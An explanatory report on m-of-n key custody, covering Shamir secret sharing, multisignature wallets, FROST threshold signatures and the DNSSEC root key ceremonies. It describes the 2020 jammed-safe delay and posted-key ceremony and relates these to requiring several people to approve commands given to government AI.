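# Failures of shared key custody in DNSSEC root ceremonies and cryptocurrency wallets, and their lessons for authorizing government AI

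## What is a threshold scheme, and in which two ways can custody of its keys fail?

In a threshold scheme, or m-of-n scheme, any m of n keyholders can together authorize an act, and fewer than m cannot. Any m keyholders who approve an act form a quorum. The keys are cryptographic, and a private key is a secret number that lets its holder produce a digital signature, a piece of data that anyone can check against a matching public key and nobody can feasibly forge without the private key. Three of seven outside volunteers must take part before the root key of the internet's naming system can be used, and the Ronin bridge, a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains, paid out once it had signatures from five of its nine keys.

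An organization that keeps its only key in one well-guarded place can lose access to it permanently through a broken computer, a sudden death or sabotage. Making copies reduces that risk, but each copy is one more thing to steal. Shamir (1979) described this dilemma in *How to Share a Secret* and proposed the m-of-n rule as a solution because it tolerates some lost keys and some stolen ones.

An unlawful order has traditionally needed many officials and soldiers to carry it out, any of whom could refuse or report it. If AI systems do that work instead, whoever can command them may need nobody's consent. People who want to stop a small group from commanding a government's AI look to threshold schemes as a way to require several people to agree again. The system would act on high-consequence commands only after m of n people in different offices had approved them. If m is smaller than n, one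 sick or obstructive keyholder could not block a lawful command.

### Shamir's secret sharing

Metal locks can enforce a threshold, but only with an impractical number of locks and keys. Shamir borrowed a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. For every group of five, there must be a lock that none of the five can open but each of the other six scientists can. Two different groups of five cannot share a lock, because together they include at least six people, who must be able to open every lock. Eleven people form 462 groups of five, so the cabinet needs 462 locks. Each scientist carries a key for every group that excludes him, which makes 252 keys.

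Shamir's replacement relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three points determine a parabola, and in general m points determine a curve of degree m−1. A person called the dealer picks a random curve of this kind whose height at x = 0 is the secret, and gives each keyholder one other point on it, called a share. Any m keyholders can combine their shares to reconstruct the curve and find the secret.

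*Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Davidson and colleagues, 2019), a bulletin of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a 3-of-5 example small enough to do by hand. All arithmetic is modulo 11, meaning only the remainder after division by 11 counts.

1. The dealer's secret is 6. The dealer draws two random numbers, 9 and 8, and forms p(x) = 6 + 9x + 8x².
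2. The dealer computes the curve at x = 1 to 5. At x = 3, for instance, the sum is 6 + 27 + 72 = 105, which leaves a remainder of 6. The five shares come to 1, 1, 6, 5 and 9.
3. Three keyholders multiply their shares by fixed weights, which depend only on which three they are, and add up the results. For keyholders 1, 2 and 3 the weights are 3, −3 and 1, and 3·1 − 3·1 + 1·6 = 6. For keyholders 3, 4 and 5 the weights are 10, −15 and 6, and 10·6 − 15·5 + 6·9 = 39, which again leaves 6.

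Keyholders 1 and 2 alone can compute 3·1 − 3·1, but they must then add a third share that they do not know. That share could be any number from 0 to 10, and each possibility gives a different secret, so the two have learned nothing about the secret. More computing power would not help them. Real systems work the same way with far larger numbers.

The method is also easy to maintain. A share is no larger than the secret, and the dealer can add a keyholder by computing one more point, without changing the other shares. The dealer can also periodically draw a new curve through the same secret. Shares from the old curve do not combine with shares from the new one, so a thief who has collected m−1 old shares must start again. Shamir warned that a departing keyholder's share is gone only if that person makes it inaccessible even to themselves.

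Using the secret is harder than storing it. In Shamir's own example, a company signs its cheques with a device that accepts any three executives' magnetic cards, rebuilds the company's key, signs, and destroys the key, so the complete key briefly exists in one machine. Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev (2019), in *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, point out that splitting a key protects it at rest, but an ordinary signing program needs the whole key as input. The dealer has also seen the key. A false share produces the wrong secret. If keyholder 3 above hands in 7 instead of 6, the three keyholders compute the secret as 7, and the arithmetic does not reveal the mistake. Cryptographers have since developed verifiable forms of secret sharing that detect false shares.

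### Multisignature wallets

A multisignature wallet is a cryptocurrency account that pays out only with signatures from m of n separate keys. Each keyholder generates a complete key pair and keeps the private key, so no key is split. The account's rule consists of the n public keys and the number m, and is stored on the blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain in identical copies.

To make a payment, someone drafts a transaction with an amount and a recipient. Each willing keyholder signs the same draft on a separate device, and wallet software gathers the signatures and submits them. The computers that maintain the ledger then check the signatures against the listed public keys and carry out the payment if the signatures come from m different keys. Bitcoin has this counting rule built into its payment language. On Ethereum, a smart contract, which is a small program on the ledger,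 usually holds the money and counts the signatures.

The wallet needs no dealer, and no single key that could pay out alone ever exists. The ledger normally keeps a public record of which keys signed, which helps investigators afterwards. Replacing a keyholder takes more effort than under Shamir's method, because the owners must change the rule on the ledger or move the money to a new account, and either step requires a quorum of the old keys. The wallet counts only keys, so five valid signatures look the same on the ledger whether five people made them or one person with five keys did.

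### Threshold signatures

A threshold signature is a single signature that holders of key shares compute jointly without ever assembling the complete key. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, reserve the term "threshold scheme" for constructions of this kind, but its older, broader sense covers any m-of-n arrangement.

*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies one such method in full. Each signer starts with a Shamir share of the group's signing key, and a coordinator who holds no secret passes messages between the signers.

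1. Each signer taking part draws two random numbers for one-time use, called nonces, keeps them secret, and publishes values computed from them.
2. The coordinator sends every signer the message and everyone's published values. From these each signer computes the same number, the challenge.
3. Each signer multiplies the key share by its weight and by the challenge, adds a mask made from the two nonces, and returns the result, a signature share.
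4. The coordinator adds up the signature shares. The sum, together with the combined published values, is the signature.

The weights come from Shamir's method. For example, if the shares are 1, 1 and 6, the weights are 3, −3 and 1, and the challenge is 2, then the three signers contribute 6, −6 and 12 before masking. These add up to 12, which is the key, 6, times the challenge, without anyone computing the key itself. Without the masks, the coordinator could divide each contribution by its weight and the challenge to get the signer's share. If signers reuse a nonce, it can also become possible to recover the key.

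The resulting signature checks against the group's public key just as one person's would, so an outsider can't tell from it what the threshold m is or who signed. This is convenient for systems designed to accept a single signature, but it leaves investigators without the record that a multisignature wallet provides.

Whether the complete key has ever existed depends on the setup. If a dealer creates the key and hands out the shares, the dealer has held all of it. If the signers instead generate the shares jointly, the key is in no single location even during setup, as Brandão and colleagues explain in the NIST bulletin. Connolly and colleagues leave this choice to whoever deploys FROST. Their document is informational, not an internet standard. The American standards work is at an early stage too. NIST scheduled 24 talks between 30 September and 13 October 2026 for teams to preview schemes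 they may later submit.

### Misuse and lockout

Custody can fail in two ways under all three constructions. A safety failure occurs when keys are used to authorize an act that the keyholders, acting properly, would not have approved, for example because a thief obtains enough keys or enough keyholders take bribes. A liveness failure, or lockout, occurs when a proper act cannot go ahead because too few keys are available.

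Misuse takes m keys, by the definition of the scheme. Lockout begins when n−m+1 of the n keys are lost, because only m−1 remain. The same number of keyholders can also cause a lockout by refusing to take part. Shamir counted this among the attractions of the scheme, because it gives a veto to a large enough minority but not to any single member.

| Scheme | Keys needed for misuse (m) | Lost keys that cause lockout (n−m+1) |
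|---|---|---|
| 3-of-7 | 3 | 5 |
| 5-of-7 | 5 | 3 |
| 5-of-9 | 5 | 5 |
| 11-of-15 | 11 | 5 |
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 |

The two numbers in each row add up to n+1. With n fixed, requiring one more approval means that misuse takes one more key and lockout takes one fewer lost key. The 3-of-3 scheme has no spare key, so losing any one key locks the owners out. In the 5-of-9 scheme the two numbers are equal. This happens when n = 2m−1, a case Shamir described as very robust. If four of the nine shares are destroyed and a thief then copies four of the remaining five, the owners can still recover the key but the thief cannot.

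Adding keyholders without changing m raises the lockout count and leaves the misuse count the same, but each additional share gives attackers another target. Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev warn that with a low threshold, the larger number of targets can make a split key easier to attack than a single one.

Lockout also differs from delay, which a single person can cause. In FROST, one signer who joins a session and then refuses to answer, or sends a malformed share, prevents that session from producing a signature. The coordinator has to notice, drop the signer and start a new session with others. The delay becomes a lockout only if fewer than m cooperative signers are left.

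### What the counts take for granted

The key counts in the table measure protection only if the keyholders are independent of one another and know what they are approving. Suppose a thief has a one in a hundred chance of stealing any given key in a year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of stealing three particular keys is one in a million. If the three keys sit on the same server, it is one in a hundred, even though the scheme is still nominally 3-of-n. Connolly and colleagues state that the security of a threshold scheme assumes an attacker who can corrupt fewer signers than the threshold. Whether a real attacker is limited in that way depends on the buildings, employers and software around the keys, and the cryptography cannot guarantee it. The NIST bulletin therefore cautions that an m-of-n property alone does not imply better security than a single key.

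A common cause is a single fault, such as shared software, a shared employer or a shared screen, that defeats several keyholders at once. The effective threshold is the smallest number of separate parties or faults that can in practice produce a quorum, regardless of the nominal threshold m. Shamir's paper describes an example that he considered a useful feature. If a company gives each executive one share, each vice-president two and the president three, any three executives can sign a cheque, and so can the president alone. The effective threshold is therefore one, although the nominal threshold is three. The designer intended this gap, and every executive could know about it. When designers intended no such gap, working out the effective threshold requires evidence about who controls which keys.

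Recovery paths and delegated permissions can also lower it. A recovery path is a second, usually weaker or slower, way to act when the normal quorum cannot be assembled. It protects against lockout, but an attacker may find it easier to use than the normal route. A delegated permission is a standing right that lets one party act, or obtain an approval, on behalf of a keyholder. It adds no new key, but it lets another party use an existing one until someone withdraws the permission.

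Keyholders must also know what they are approving, and even fully independent keyholders can lack that knowledge. Blind signing means approving a request without any independent way to check what it will do. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers examine each message before they sign. For a cryptocurrency payment, this could mean confirming that the relevant stakeholders allow and intend the transaction. They leave how to check to each application, because FROST, like the other two constructions, works equally well when the signers have misunderstood the message.

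## How is the signing key of the internet's naming system guarded?

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses computers use to reach one another. Its designers gave it no strong security, so a forged answer could send a user to an impostor's machine. The Domain Name System Security Extensions (DNSSEC) let the operator of each part of the system sign its records, and let resolvers, the programs that look up names, check the signatures. A valid signature shows where a record came from and that nobody altered it on the way.

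The signatures form a chain. The operator of .org signs a hash of example.org's public key. A hash is a short string computed from data, and it changes if the data changes. The root zone, the list of top-level domains, contains a signed hash of .org's key. The root has no zone above it to sign its key, so a resolver must already hold the public half of the root key, known as the trust anchor, to check the chain.

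### Two keys and two organizations

Two private keys sign the root zone. The key signing key, or root key, signs only the root's list of public keys. The zone signing key signs everything else, such as the entry for .org. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), operates the root key using ICANN's staff and buildings. ICANN coordinates the naming system. Verisign, which compiles and distributes the root zone, holds the zone signing key. Most zones have a single operator for both keys, as Verisign notes in *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (CircleID, 2023).

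This division lets PTI keep the root key, the more valuable of the two, offline. Verisign signs the zone every day with a largely automatic system, while PTI needs the root key about four times a year, to certify the zone signing keys for the coming quarter. Someone who misused the root key could certify a false zone signing key and then sign false records for any name, but would still have to get those records to the victims' resolvers. ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) bars anyone who shares control of one key from sharing control of the other.

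### The people and what they hold

PTI uses the root key at scheduled events called key ceremonies, held in either Culpeper, Virginia, or El Segundo, California. PTI performs the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) function and publishes its records under that name. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) sets out who must take part in a ceremony.

| Role | Number | What each person controls |
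|---|---|---|
| Ceremony Administrator | at least 2 per site | conducts the ceremony; holds a guard key that fits every deposit box |
| Internal Witness | at least 2 per site | accompanies the administrator into the inner rooms and attests to what happened |
| Safe Security Controller 1 | 2 per site | combination of the equipment safe |
| Safe Security Controller 2 | 2 per site | combination of the credentials safe |
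| Crypto Officer | 7 per site | key to one deposit box |
| Recovery Key Share Holder | 7 in total | one share of the key that decrypts the backups |

The Crypto Officers and Recovery Key Share Holders come from the internet's technical community. They must belong to separate organizations and have no affiliation with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. PTI fills the other roles. A signing ceremony takes at least nine people: an administrator, two Internal Witnesses, one controller for each safe, three Crypto Officers and a system administrator who handles equipment faults.

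### A quarterly ceremony from entry to resealing

IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) gives the timetable for 12 November 2026 in Culpeper: check-in and lunch from 11:30 a.m., the ceremony from 1 p.m. to 5:30 p.m., and then a debriefing. PTI kept the next day free in case something went wrong.

**Entry.** PTI divides each facility into seven tiers. The first three lie between the outside world and the ceremony room. Staff pass through them with two-factor authentication, but the Crypto Officers have no access of their own and need an escort at all times. The administrator may enter the ceremony room, Tier 4, only with an Internal Witness, and neither may stay there alone. Inside the ceremony room is a cage called the safe room, Tier 5, and entering it also requires both roles.

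One controller opens the equipment safe, which contains the hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that store the root key and sign with it without revealing it. A different controller opens the credentials safe. PTI does not let anyone serve as a controller for both safes, or at both sites.

The credentials safe contains a deposit box for each of the site's seven Crypto Officers. Opening a box requires both the administrator's guard key and the officer's own key. The box holds the officer's activation card, a smartcard in a numbered tamper-evident bag that shows damage if anyone has opened it. Three officers must be present before anyone opens a box.

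**Activation.** The participants take the cards and an HSM to the ceremony room, which has a signing computer with no network connection. IANA publishes the computer's operating system and its hash so that outsiders can inspect the software. Three officers' cards then go into the HSM one at a time, each with a PIN. The HSM can now sign, and at least three officers must stay while it is active. The HSM contains the complete root key throughout. PTI has split only the data that activates the device, so the three-card threshold controls access to a whole key.

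Verisign prepares a key signing request, a file that lists the zone signing keys for the coming quarter. It signs the key sets in the file with its current zone signing key to prove that it holds the private half. Before the ceremony, PTI receives the file over an authenticated connection and checks its hash with Verisign through a separate channel. Staff carry the file to the offline computer on removable media.

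Anyone who swapped the file in transit could get the root key to certify a false one. To prevent this, a Verisign representative whom the participants know reads the hash aloud, in person or over a loudspeaker phone, and they compare it with the hash of the file they have. The 2022 procedure also accepts an automatic check that ties the new request to Verisign's previous one. A matching hash shows the officers that they are certifying the keys Verisign sent, but they have to rely on Verisign to have kept those keys safe.

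The HSM signs the key sets, and the administrator exports them for return to Verisign, which checks the signatures against the public root key. In November 2026 PTI was partway through replacing the root key and, according to the logs, did four signing runs. These left PTI free to continue the replacement, pause it or back out.

**Resealing.** Staff deactivate the HSM, preferably with different cards from those that activated it. The HSM and the cards go into signed and sealed tamper-evident bags and back into the safes before any participant may leave. The bags carry serial numbers, so a thief cannot simply swap in a new one.

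The participants follow a script that IANA publishes in advance. Internal Witnesses attest that everyone has kept to it, as do external witnesses unaffiliated with PTI or ICANN. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59* (2025) invites the public to observe, with a few people in the room and the rest watching a live broadcast. After the November 2026 ceremony, IANA posted the annotated script, footage from three audit cameras and the logs of the signing computer and the HSM. A public accounting firm independent of PTI, ICANN and Verisign audits the operation every year. PTI keeps its audit data on site for at least a year and then in an archive for at least ten.

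### Where the security lies

A Crypto Officer keeps a metal key to a box in a building run by others, but holds no part of the root key or the data that activates it. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires PTI to store every component needed to activate an HSM inside each facility. The PIN adds no security, because the same public document sets it to 11223344 for all the cards. A thief with an HSM and three cards would need no information from the officers. An advantage of the shared PIN is that no officer can cause a lockout by forgetting it.

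The doors, safes and boxes therefore protect the key, as does the number of people needed to open them. This works well against outsiders, who would have to defeat every layer, and also against the officers, since seven dishonest officers could not reach their own cards without the operator's staff.

It is weaker against the staff. One administrator, one Internal Witness and one controller for each safe can together open the rooms and both safes. Only the locks on the deposit boxes then protect the cards, and PTI has a procedure for forcing a box open when an officer's key is unavailable. If the four forced three boxes without permission, they would have everything they needed to sign. Such a conspiracy would therefore need only four people, all in roles that PTI fills, and no Crypto Officer.

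The officers still make the conspiracy much harder to conceal. Staff can't sign without them in normal operation, so dishonest staff would have to force boxes open on camera, in a room that logs each entry. An officer who later found the damage could raise the alarm. That would help because ICANN has committed to being able to publish an interim trust anchor within 48 hours of a compromise. However, resolver operators would still have to adopt it, and the forger could use the stolen signatures in the meantime.

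ICANN has put a number on the risk of collusion. It assumes that 5 percent of the people in trusted roles are dishonest, and says that the chance of finding a group that could collude is then below one in a million. The claim holds for the signing quorum at a site with the minimum staff:

1. Four roles at the site (administrator, Internal Witness and the two kinds of controller) have two holders each. The chance that at least one of two holders is dishonest is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975.
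2. The chance that at least three of the seven Crypto Officers are dishonest is about 0.0038.
3. All five conditions must hold at once, and 0.0975⁴ × 0.0038 is about 0.00000034, or one in three million.

Step 3 assumes that the holders are independent. If a common cause, such as an order from the employer, corrupted someone in each of the four staff roles, the chance of a full set would depend only on the officers and would be 0.0038, or about one in 270. If the staff were also willing to force open the boxes, they would not need the officers at all.

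The result also depends on the number of staff. PTI prefers to have four administrators and four Internal Witnesses in total, who may serve both sites. If all of them have access to one site, the same calculation gives about 1.2 in a million, slightly above ICANN's limit. Having more people in each role makes it easier to hold a ceremony on time but gives a conspirator more people to recruit.

### Backups, recovery shares and the second site

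PTI keeps encrypted copies of the root key in case the HSMs fail. A second threshold scheme protects the key that decrypts these backups. PTI has split that key into seven shares, and any five Recovery Key Share Holders can rebuild it. They keep their shares on smartcards in tamper-evident bags, in bank deposit boxes or similar places near where they live or work. PTI's newer HSMs use a different kind of backup key, called a domain key, also with a 5-of-7 rule.

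Share holders have a physical independence from the operator that Crypto Officers lack, because part of the secret is kept outside the operator's premises. Staff who stole a backup could not read it without five shares. Five share holders who conspired would still need the backup, which is in the equipment safe and can be reached only with an administrator, an Internal Witness and a controller.

Losing only three shares would make the backups unreadable. PTI can accept this risk because it rarely needs the backups, and the working HSMs still contain the root key. It can activate those HSMs and issue a new set of shares, but all seven share holders must then attend. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 53 Day 1* (2024) lists replacing two share holders and reissuing recovery credentials among the day's objectives.

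A share kept in a bank for years could disappear without anyone noticing, so PTI takes a yearly inventory in which each share holder must prove possession of the share. The 2025 policy sets no such yearly check for the officers' deposit-box keys. It only requires PTI to keep a list of officers and their keys and to organize handovers and recovery. An officer who attends a ceremony shows that the key works, but only three of seven officers are needed and each site is normally used twice a year, so some officers may not use their keys for a long time.

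Because holders must be unaffiliated, PTI has no contract that obliges them to turn up. It manages this partly by having several holders and partly by replacing them over time. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* records that one officer was replaced in Culpeper in October 2024 and two in El Segundo in February 2025. PTI checks the background of everyone in a trusted role before appointment and at least every five years afterwards.

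Each site has its own seven Crypto Officers, and none may serve both, while the seven share holders serve both sites. Both sites store the root key, and PTI may not start using a new one until copies have reached each of them. If a fire destroyed one building, the other would still have a working key and a separate group of officers. PTI also renews the equipment at these ceremonies. In February 2026 it introduced a backup HSM in El Segundo, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026). It destroyed two HSMs in Culpeper in April and two in El Segundo in August, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) and *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026).

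### Why the signatures expire

PTI divides the quarter into nine slots, normally of ten days each, and gives Verisign a separately signed key set for each slot. Each signature is valid for 21 days, the maximum ICANN allows, so it overlaps with the next one and a short delay in publication does no harm.

Signatures expire quickly, which limits how long an attacker can use an old one. Suppose a thief copied the zone signing key and Verisign replaced it. The thief could still present the old key with the root key's signature on it, and resolvers would accept both until the signature expired. That would take at most 21 days, unless the thief had also obtained signatures meant for later slots. ICANN therefore classes signatures for future publication as confidential.

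Signatures made in advance also reduce the need for a quorum, because Verisign can publish them without asking the officers again. A large enough stock would make the ceremony a formality. ICANN's second limit, that no signature may expire more than 180 days in the future, keeps the stock small. The table applies both limits to the four ceremonies of 2026.

| Ceremony | Site | Quarter covered | Days before the quarter began | Days until the last signature expires (approx.) |
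|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February | El Segundo | April–June 2026 | 49 | 150 |
| 30 April | Culpeper | July–September 2026 | 62 | 163 |
| 12 August | El Segundo | October–December 2026 | 50 | 151 |
| 12 November | Culpeper | January–March 2027 | 50 | 151 |

A ceremony that also covered the following quarter would produce signatures that expire about 240 days ahead, which exceeds the 180-day limit. PTI therefore has to assemble three officers again roughly every three months. Since April 2020, its policy has allowed it to sign further ahead in a disaster, but it must hold back the extra signatures until they come within the limit, and executives at both PTI and Verisign must approve.

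The opposite danger is that the signatures run out. ICANN requires each ceremony to take place at least 33 days before the start of the quarter it covers. If PTI discovered at a ceremony that the root key was gone, it would have 48 hours to produce a new one, and resolver operators would then get at least 30 days' notice to install the new trust anchor. During those 32 days, Verisign could keep publishing signatures it already had. All four ceremonies in 2026 left more time than the rule requires.

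### The 2008 proposal to divide the key among organizations

One operator now keeps every HSM and every activation card. In 2008 the US government, which oversaw changes to the root zone at the time, considered dividing the key among several organizations. In *Enhancing the Security and Stability of the Internet's Domain Name* (2008), the NTIA, the Department of Commerce's telecommunications agency, asked for public comment on who should sign the zone. One of the supporting diagrams, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, showed a process in which two or more organizations would each hold a share of the root key and combine enough shares to reconstruct it.

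VeriSign had proposed something similar that September. Under its plan, as described in the Internet Governance Project's *VeriSign's plan to sign the root* (2008), VeriSign would hold the zone signing key and several organizations would generate the root key together under an m-of-n rule. Contemporaries disagreed about which government diagram matched the plan. Lamb (2008), in slides on ICANN's own proposal, matched it to flow 5, while Netnod's *Signing the DNS Root* called it basically number 6.

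Some engineers thought getting the root signed mattered more than who held the key. CircleID's *Proposal for Signing the DNSSEC Root* (2008) introduces a response from a group of DNSSEC specialists, who supported signing by either of the parties already trusted to put information into the root.

Another objection, which David Conrad raised in a mailing-list exchange that Larson (2008) quotes in *NTIA NoI*, was to the threshold itself. Conrad argued that a root key ceremony would happen only once in several years, so everyone with a part in it should have to attend, and anyone who couldn't should be replaced beforehand. An m-of-n rule would instead allow a key to be created without some of its keyholders. His argument depended on ceremonies being rare. With four a year, requiring everyone to attend would let any one absent officer postpone the signing.

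The US Department of Commerce (2009) chose to fit DNSSEC into the existing division of work to minimize new steps and changes of responsibility. VeriSign would sign the zone and hold the zone signing key, and ICANN would distribute the root's public key. The root zone has been signed since 2010, with ICANN's side in charge of the root key.

This design kept the m-of-n rule but applies it to individuals whom one operator admits to its building. Under flow 6, staff who broke into their own organization's safes would have found only one share of the key. However, several organizations would have had to coordinate each time they used the key. They would also have had to reassemble the whole key to sign with it, leaving it exposed at that moment, as in Shamir's example of a company with a cheque-signing machine.

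## What happens when a root key ceremony cannot go ahead as planned?

For ten years nobody had to reschedule a root key ceremony. Then, within about ten weeks in 2020, a jammed safe delayed one ceremony and the coronavirus pandemic kept the Crypto Officers away from the next.

### The jammed safe of February 2020

PTI had scheduled ceremony 40 for 1 p.m. on Wednesday, 12 February 2020, in El Segundo. The manufacturer was phasing out the locks on both safes, so staff and contractors planned to open each safe and replace its lock before the ceremony. They replaced one, but on Tuesday the 11th the other failed while the safe was shut, leaving signing hardware locked inside. APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), an account by one of the officers present, includes a photograph of the jammed safe.

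That evening PTI's president, Kim Davies, postponed the ceremony. In *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, Davies (2020) told the ceremony mailing list that the key was in no danger, that DNSSEC would keep working, and that PTI might move the ceremony to its replica site in Culpeper. Moving it would have required different officers, since El Segundo's have no deposit boxes in Culpeper.

On Wednesday PTI briefed the officers and made a plan. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) lists the repair for Friday the 14th and the ceremony for 10 a.m. on Saturday. Davies (2020), in *Update on Root KSK Ceremony 40*, expected to know by late Friday whether the repair would need more time.

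A locksmith started drilling on Friday morning. The manufacturer prescribes drilling for a lock that fails in this way, and PTI expected it to take a few hours. It took 20 hours, according to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed*, while staff guarded the site in shifts. Davies (2020) announced at 2:10 p.m. on Saturday, in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*, that the safe was open and the ceremony would start at about 4 p.m. That was midnight UTC, so IANA's archive dates the ceremony 16 February. The participants skipped a few optional steps and signed the keys for the second quarter.

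In principle, a 3-of-7 scheme keeps working after the loss of any four keys, but the key counts don't account for equipment that every officer depends on. PTI had its three officers in California, but one lock still delayed the ceremony because they couldn't use their cards without the HSMs behind it.

The officers' travel plans were almost a second obstacle. Officers usually come for two days, the ceremony day and a reserve day. APNIC reports that three could stay longer, exactly as many as PTI needed. With only two, PTI would have had to bring officers back later or add the work to the spring ceremony in Culpeper.

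PTI had time to wait because it signs well in advance. Verisign would not need the new signatures until 1 April, 46 days after the ceremony. Under the 33-day rule in the current practice statement, PTI could have waited until 28 February.

### Posted keys in April 2020

The next ceremony was due in Culpeper on 23 April and had to produce signatures for July. In late March, Davies set out three options on a mailing list for DNS operators, in a message that Myasoedov (2020) quotes in his reply. PTI could hold the ceremony as planned with officers from around the world, move it to another date and use only officers who lived in the United States, or have staff run it alone. PTI was already concentrating on the staff-only option. About six staff would attend and use three officers' credentials. The officers could send in their deposit-box keys, or PTI could drill the boxes.

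A subscriber asked whether three officers might come if PTI protected them well enough. Davies replied on 31 March that PTI had checked again with everyone who had agreed to attend (*Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, 2020). Some had withdrawn for personal reasons or because of government or company restrictions, and the lack of flights affected others. He was not highly confident that PTI could assemble a normal quorum.

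Another subscriber asked how PTI would use the key material or passphrases of absent people. Eklund Löwinder (2020), in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, answered that the officers have no passphrase. PTI needed only their deposit-box keys, which they could send by post.

ICANN's Board approved the plan on 16 April. According to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020), the Board discussed four options, the last of which was to stop signing the root zone, which carried a "risk of widespread outages". Resolvers that check signatures reject records whose signatures have expired, so their users would have lost access to websites and email.

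PTI moved the ceremony to El Segundo, closer to its staff. The Register described the arrangements a few days beforehand:

1. Four officers wrapped their keys in opaque material and sent them in tamper-evident bags.
2. Staff would leave the bags sealed until the ceremony, so that each officer could see on video that the key was in the condition in which it had left.
3. Staff would stand in for the officers and open the boxes. The officers would watch a live stream and take part through a private chat, and the independent auditor would also watch remotely.
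4. Staff would wrap the keys again, and four staff members would separately arrange for couriers to return them.

The fourth key gave PTI one spare in case a parcel went missing or an officer objected to its condition.

The ceremony took place on the planned date. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) lists signatures for three quarters (July 2020 to March 2021) instead of the usual one. Timestamps in the log filenames show that the three signing runs started within 13 minutes of one another, so once PTI had the cards and the HSM in one room, producing another six months of signatures took only minutes.

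PTI kept the later signatures in storage. On 16 November, its cryptographic key manager reported that Verisign had received the last set, for the first quarter of 2021 (Pavez, 2020). If PTI had released that set in April, the last signature in it would have been almost a year from expiring. By November, that signature had about five months left, within ICANN's 180-day limit.

Ceremony 42, in February 2021, also produced signatures for three quarters. Together, the two ceremonies covered 18 months, which normally takes six ceremonies. For the 294 days between them, PTI did not need any officer to approve a signature, and the safety of the stored signatures depended on PTI.

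### Does an absent officer still have a say?

Sergey Myasoedov, a subscriber to the operators' list, objected to using credentials without their holders present. He wrote, without further argument, that this would "shatter confidence" in the system of community representatives, whether PTI used keys sent by post or a drill.

Davies asked him what exactly worried him and how PTI could remedy it, since PTI might have no other choice. He said officers would take part remotely as actively as they could, much as at a regular ceremony. They would oversee the custody of their credentials and could interject and give advice.

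His answer is stronger for posted keys than for drilled boxes. An officer who distrusts a plan can decline to send a key. Staff need three of the seven keys, so if five officers decline, staff cannot reach a quorum without force. Drilling the boxes removes that choice. Posting the keys therefore preserved the officers' veto until they handed over the parcels.

After that, the officers had much less power. Mailing a key gives staff permission to use it until they return it. An officer in the room who sees something wrong can refuse to unlock the box or hand over the card, but one watching a live stream can only type an objection and hope the staff stop. On 23 April, staff had the guard key, the officers' keys, the safes and the HSMs, so a single organization could produce a quorum.

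PTI's staff could already have forced the boxes open in any year, but that would have left damage. With the mailed keys, a dishonest operator could open a box without leaving any. The sealed bags and the video were meant to make up for this. An officer could use them to check that nobody had used the key on the way to the ceremony, but would have to trust the courier arrangements on the way back.

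Davies also pointed out, in the message that Myasoedov quoted, that ICANN had designed the facilities to allow staff-only ceremonies for recovery. The operator normally relied on the officers' presence to earn trust in the key, but it had always kept a way to sign without them. Myasoedov's concern applies to that design as much as to the 2020 ceremony.

### The disaster procedure

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025), version 3.8, sets out what PTI may do when a normal ceremony is impossible. It defines a disruption as the inability to act within the required time. A delay does not count if PTI can fix the problem or reschedule the ceremony in time, so the jammed safe was not a disruption in this sense. On 7 April 2020, PTI added a scenario for producing signatures that cover an extended period, 16 days before it used the method.

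| Situation | What PTI does | Root key |
|---|---|---|
| Officers absent, at least one site open | postpones if time allows; otherwise uses keys the officers send or drills their boxes | unchanged |
| Both sites closed | makes a temporary root key in an HSM elsewhere | replaced |
| Long absence or closure likely | signs several quarters in advance and stores the later signatures | unchanged |
| Key compromised, at least one site open | destroys the old key if possible and makes another in a different HSM | replaced |
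| Key compromised, both sites closed | makes a temporary root key in an HSM elsewhere | replaced |
| All HSMs failed, but a site, the backup and the share holders available | rebuilds the key from the backup | unchanged |
| All HSMs failed, and the sites, the backup or the share holders unavailable | makes a new or temporary root key | replaced |

If the officers cannot come but a site is open, PTI first tells them it needs a ceremony and looks for a later date. If the current signatures would expire before then, staff film the event, prepare attestations and drill the boxes they cannot open with keys. If there is time, PTI can instead arrange for officers to send their keys with a documented chain of custody. Staff then sign Verisign's request as usual. Once enough officers can attend, PTI holds an extraordinary ceremony to sign a new request and give them new box keys.

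This procedure entitles the officers to notice, but PTI does not need their agreement. Advance signing requires approval from executives at ICANN and PTI. The steps for drilling a box do not name anyone who must approve it.

Once staff have drilled three boxes, the quorum's protection depends on publicity and records, because resolvers accept the resulting signatures like any others. Although the film and the attestations cannot stop staff from making a signature, they let outsiders find out what the staff signed, so anyone planning misuse risks discovery.

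The strength of this protection depends on who makes the records and who sees them. The procedure requires a film and attestations when a box is drilled, but it does not require outsiders to attest or PTI to broadcast the event. PTI did broadcast the April 2020 ceremony and later published its camera footage and logs. But PTI could follow the same written steps with only staff present and no live audience, which would give the public much less warning.

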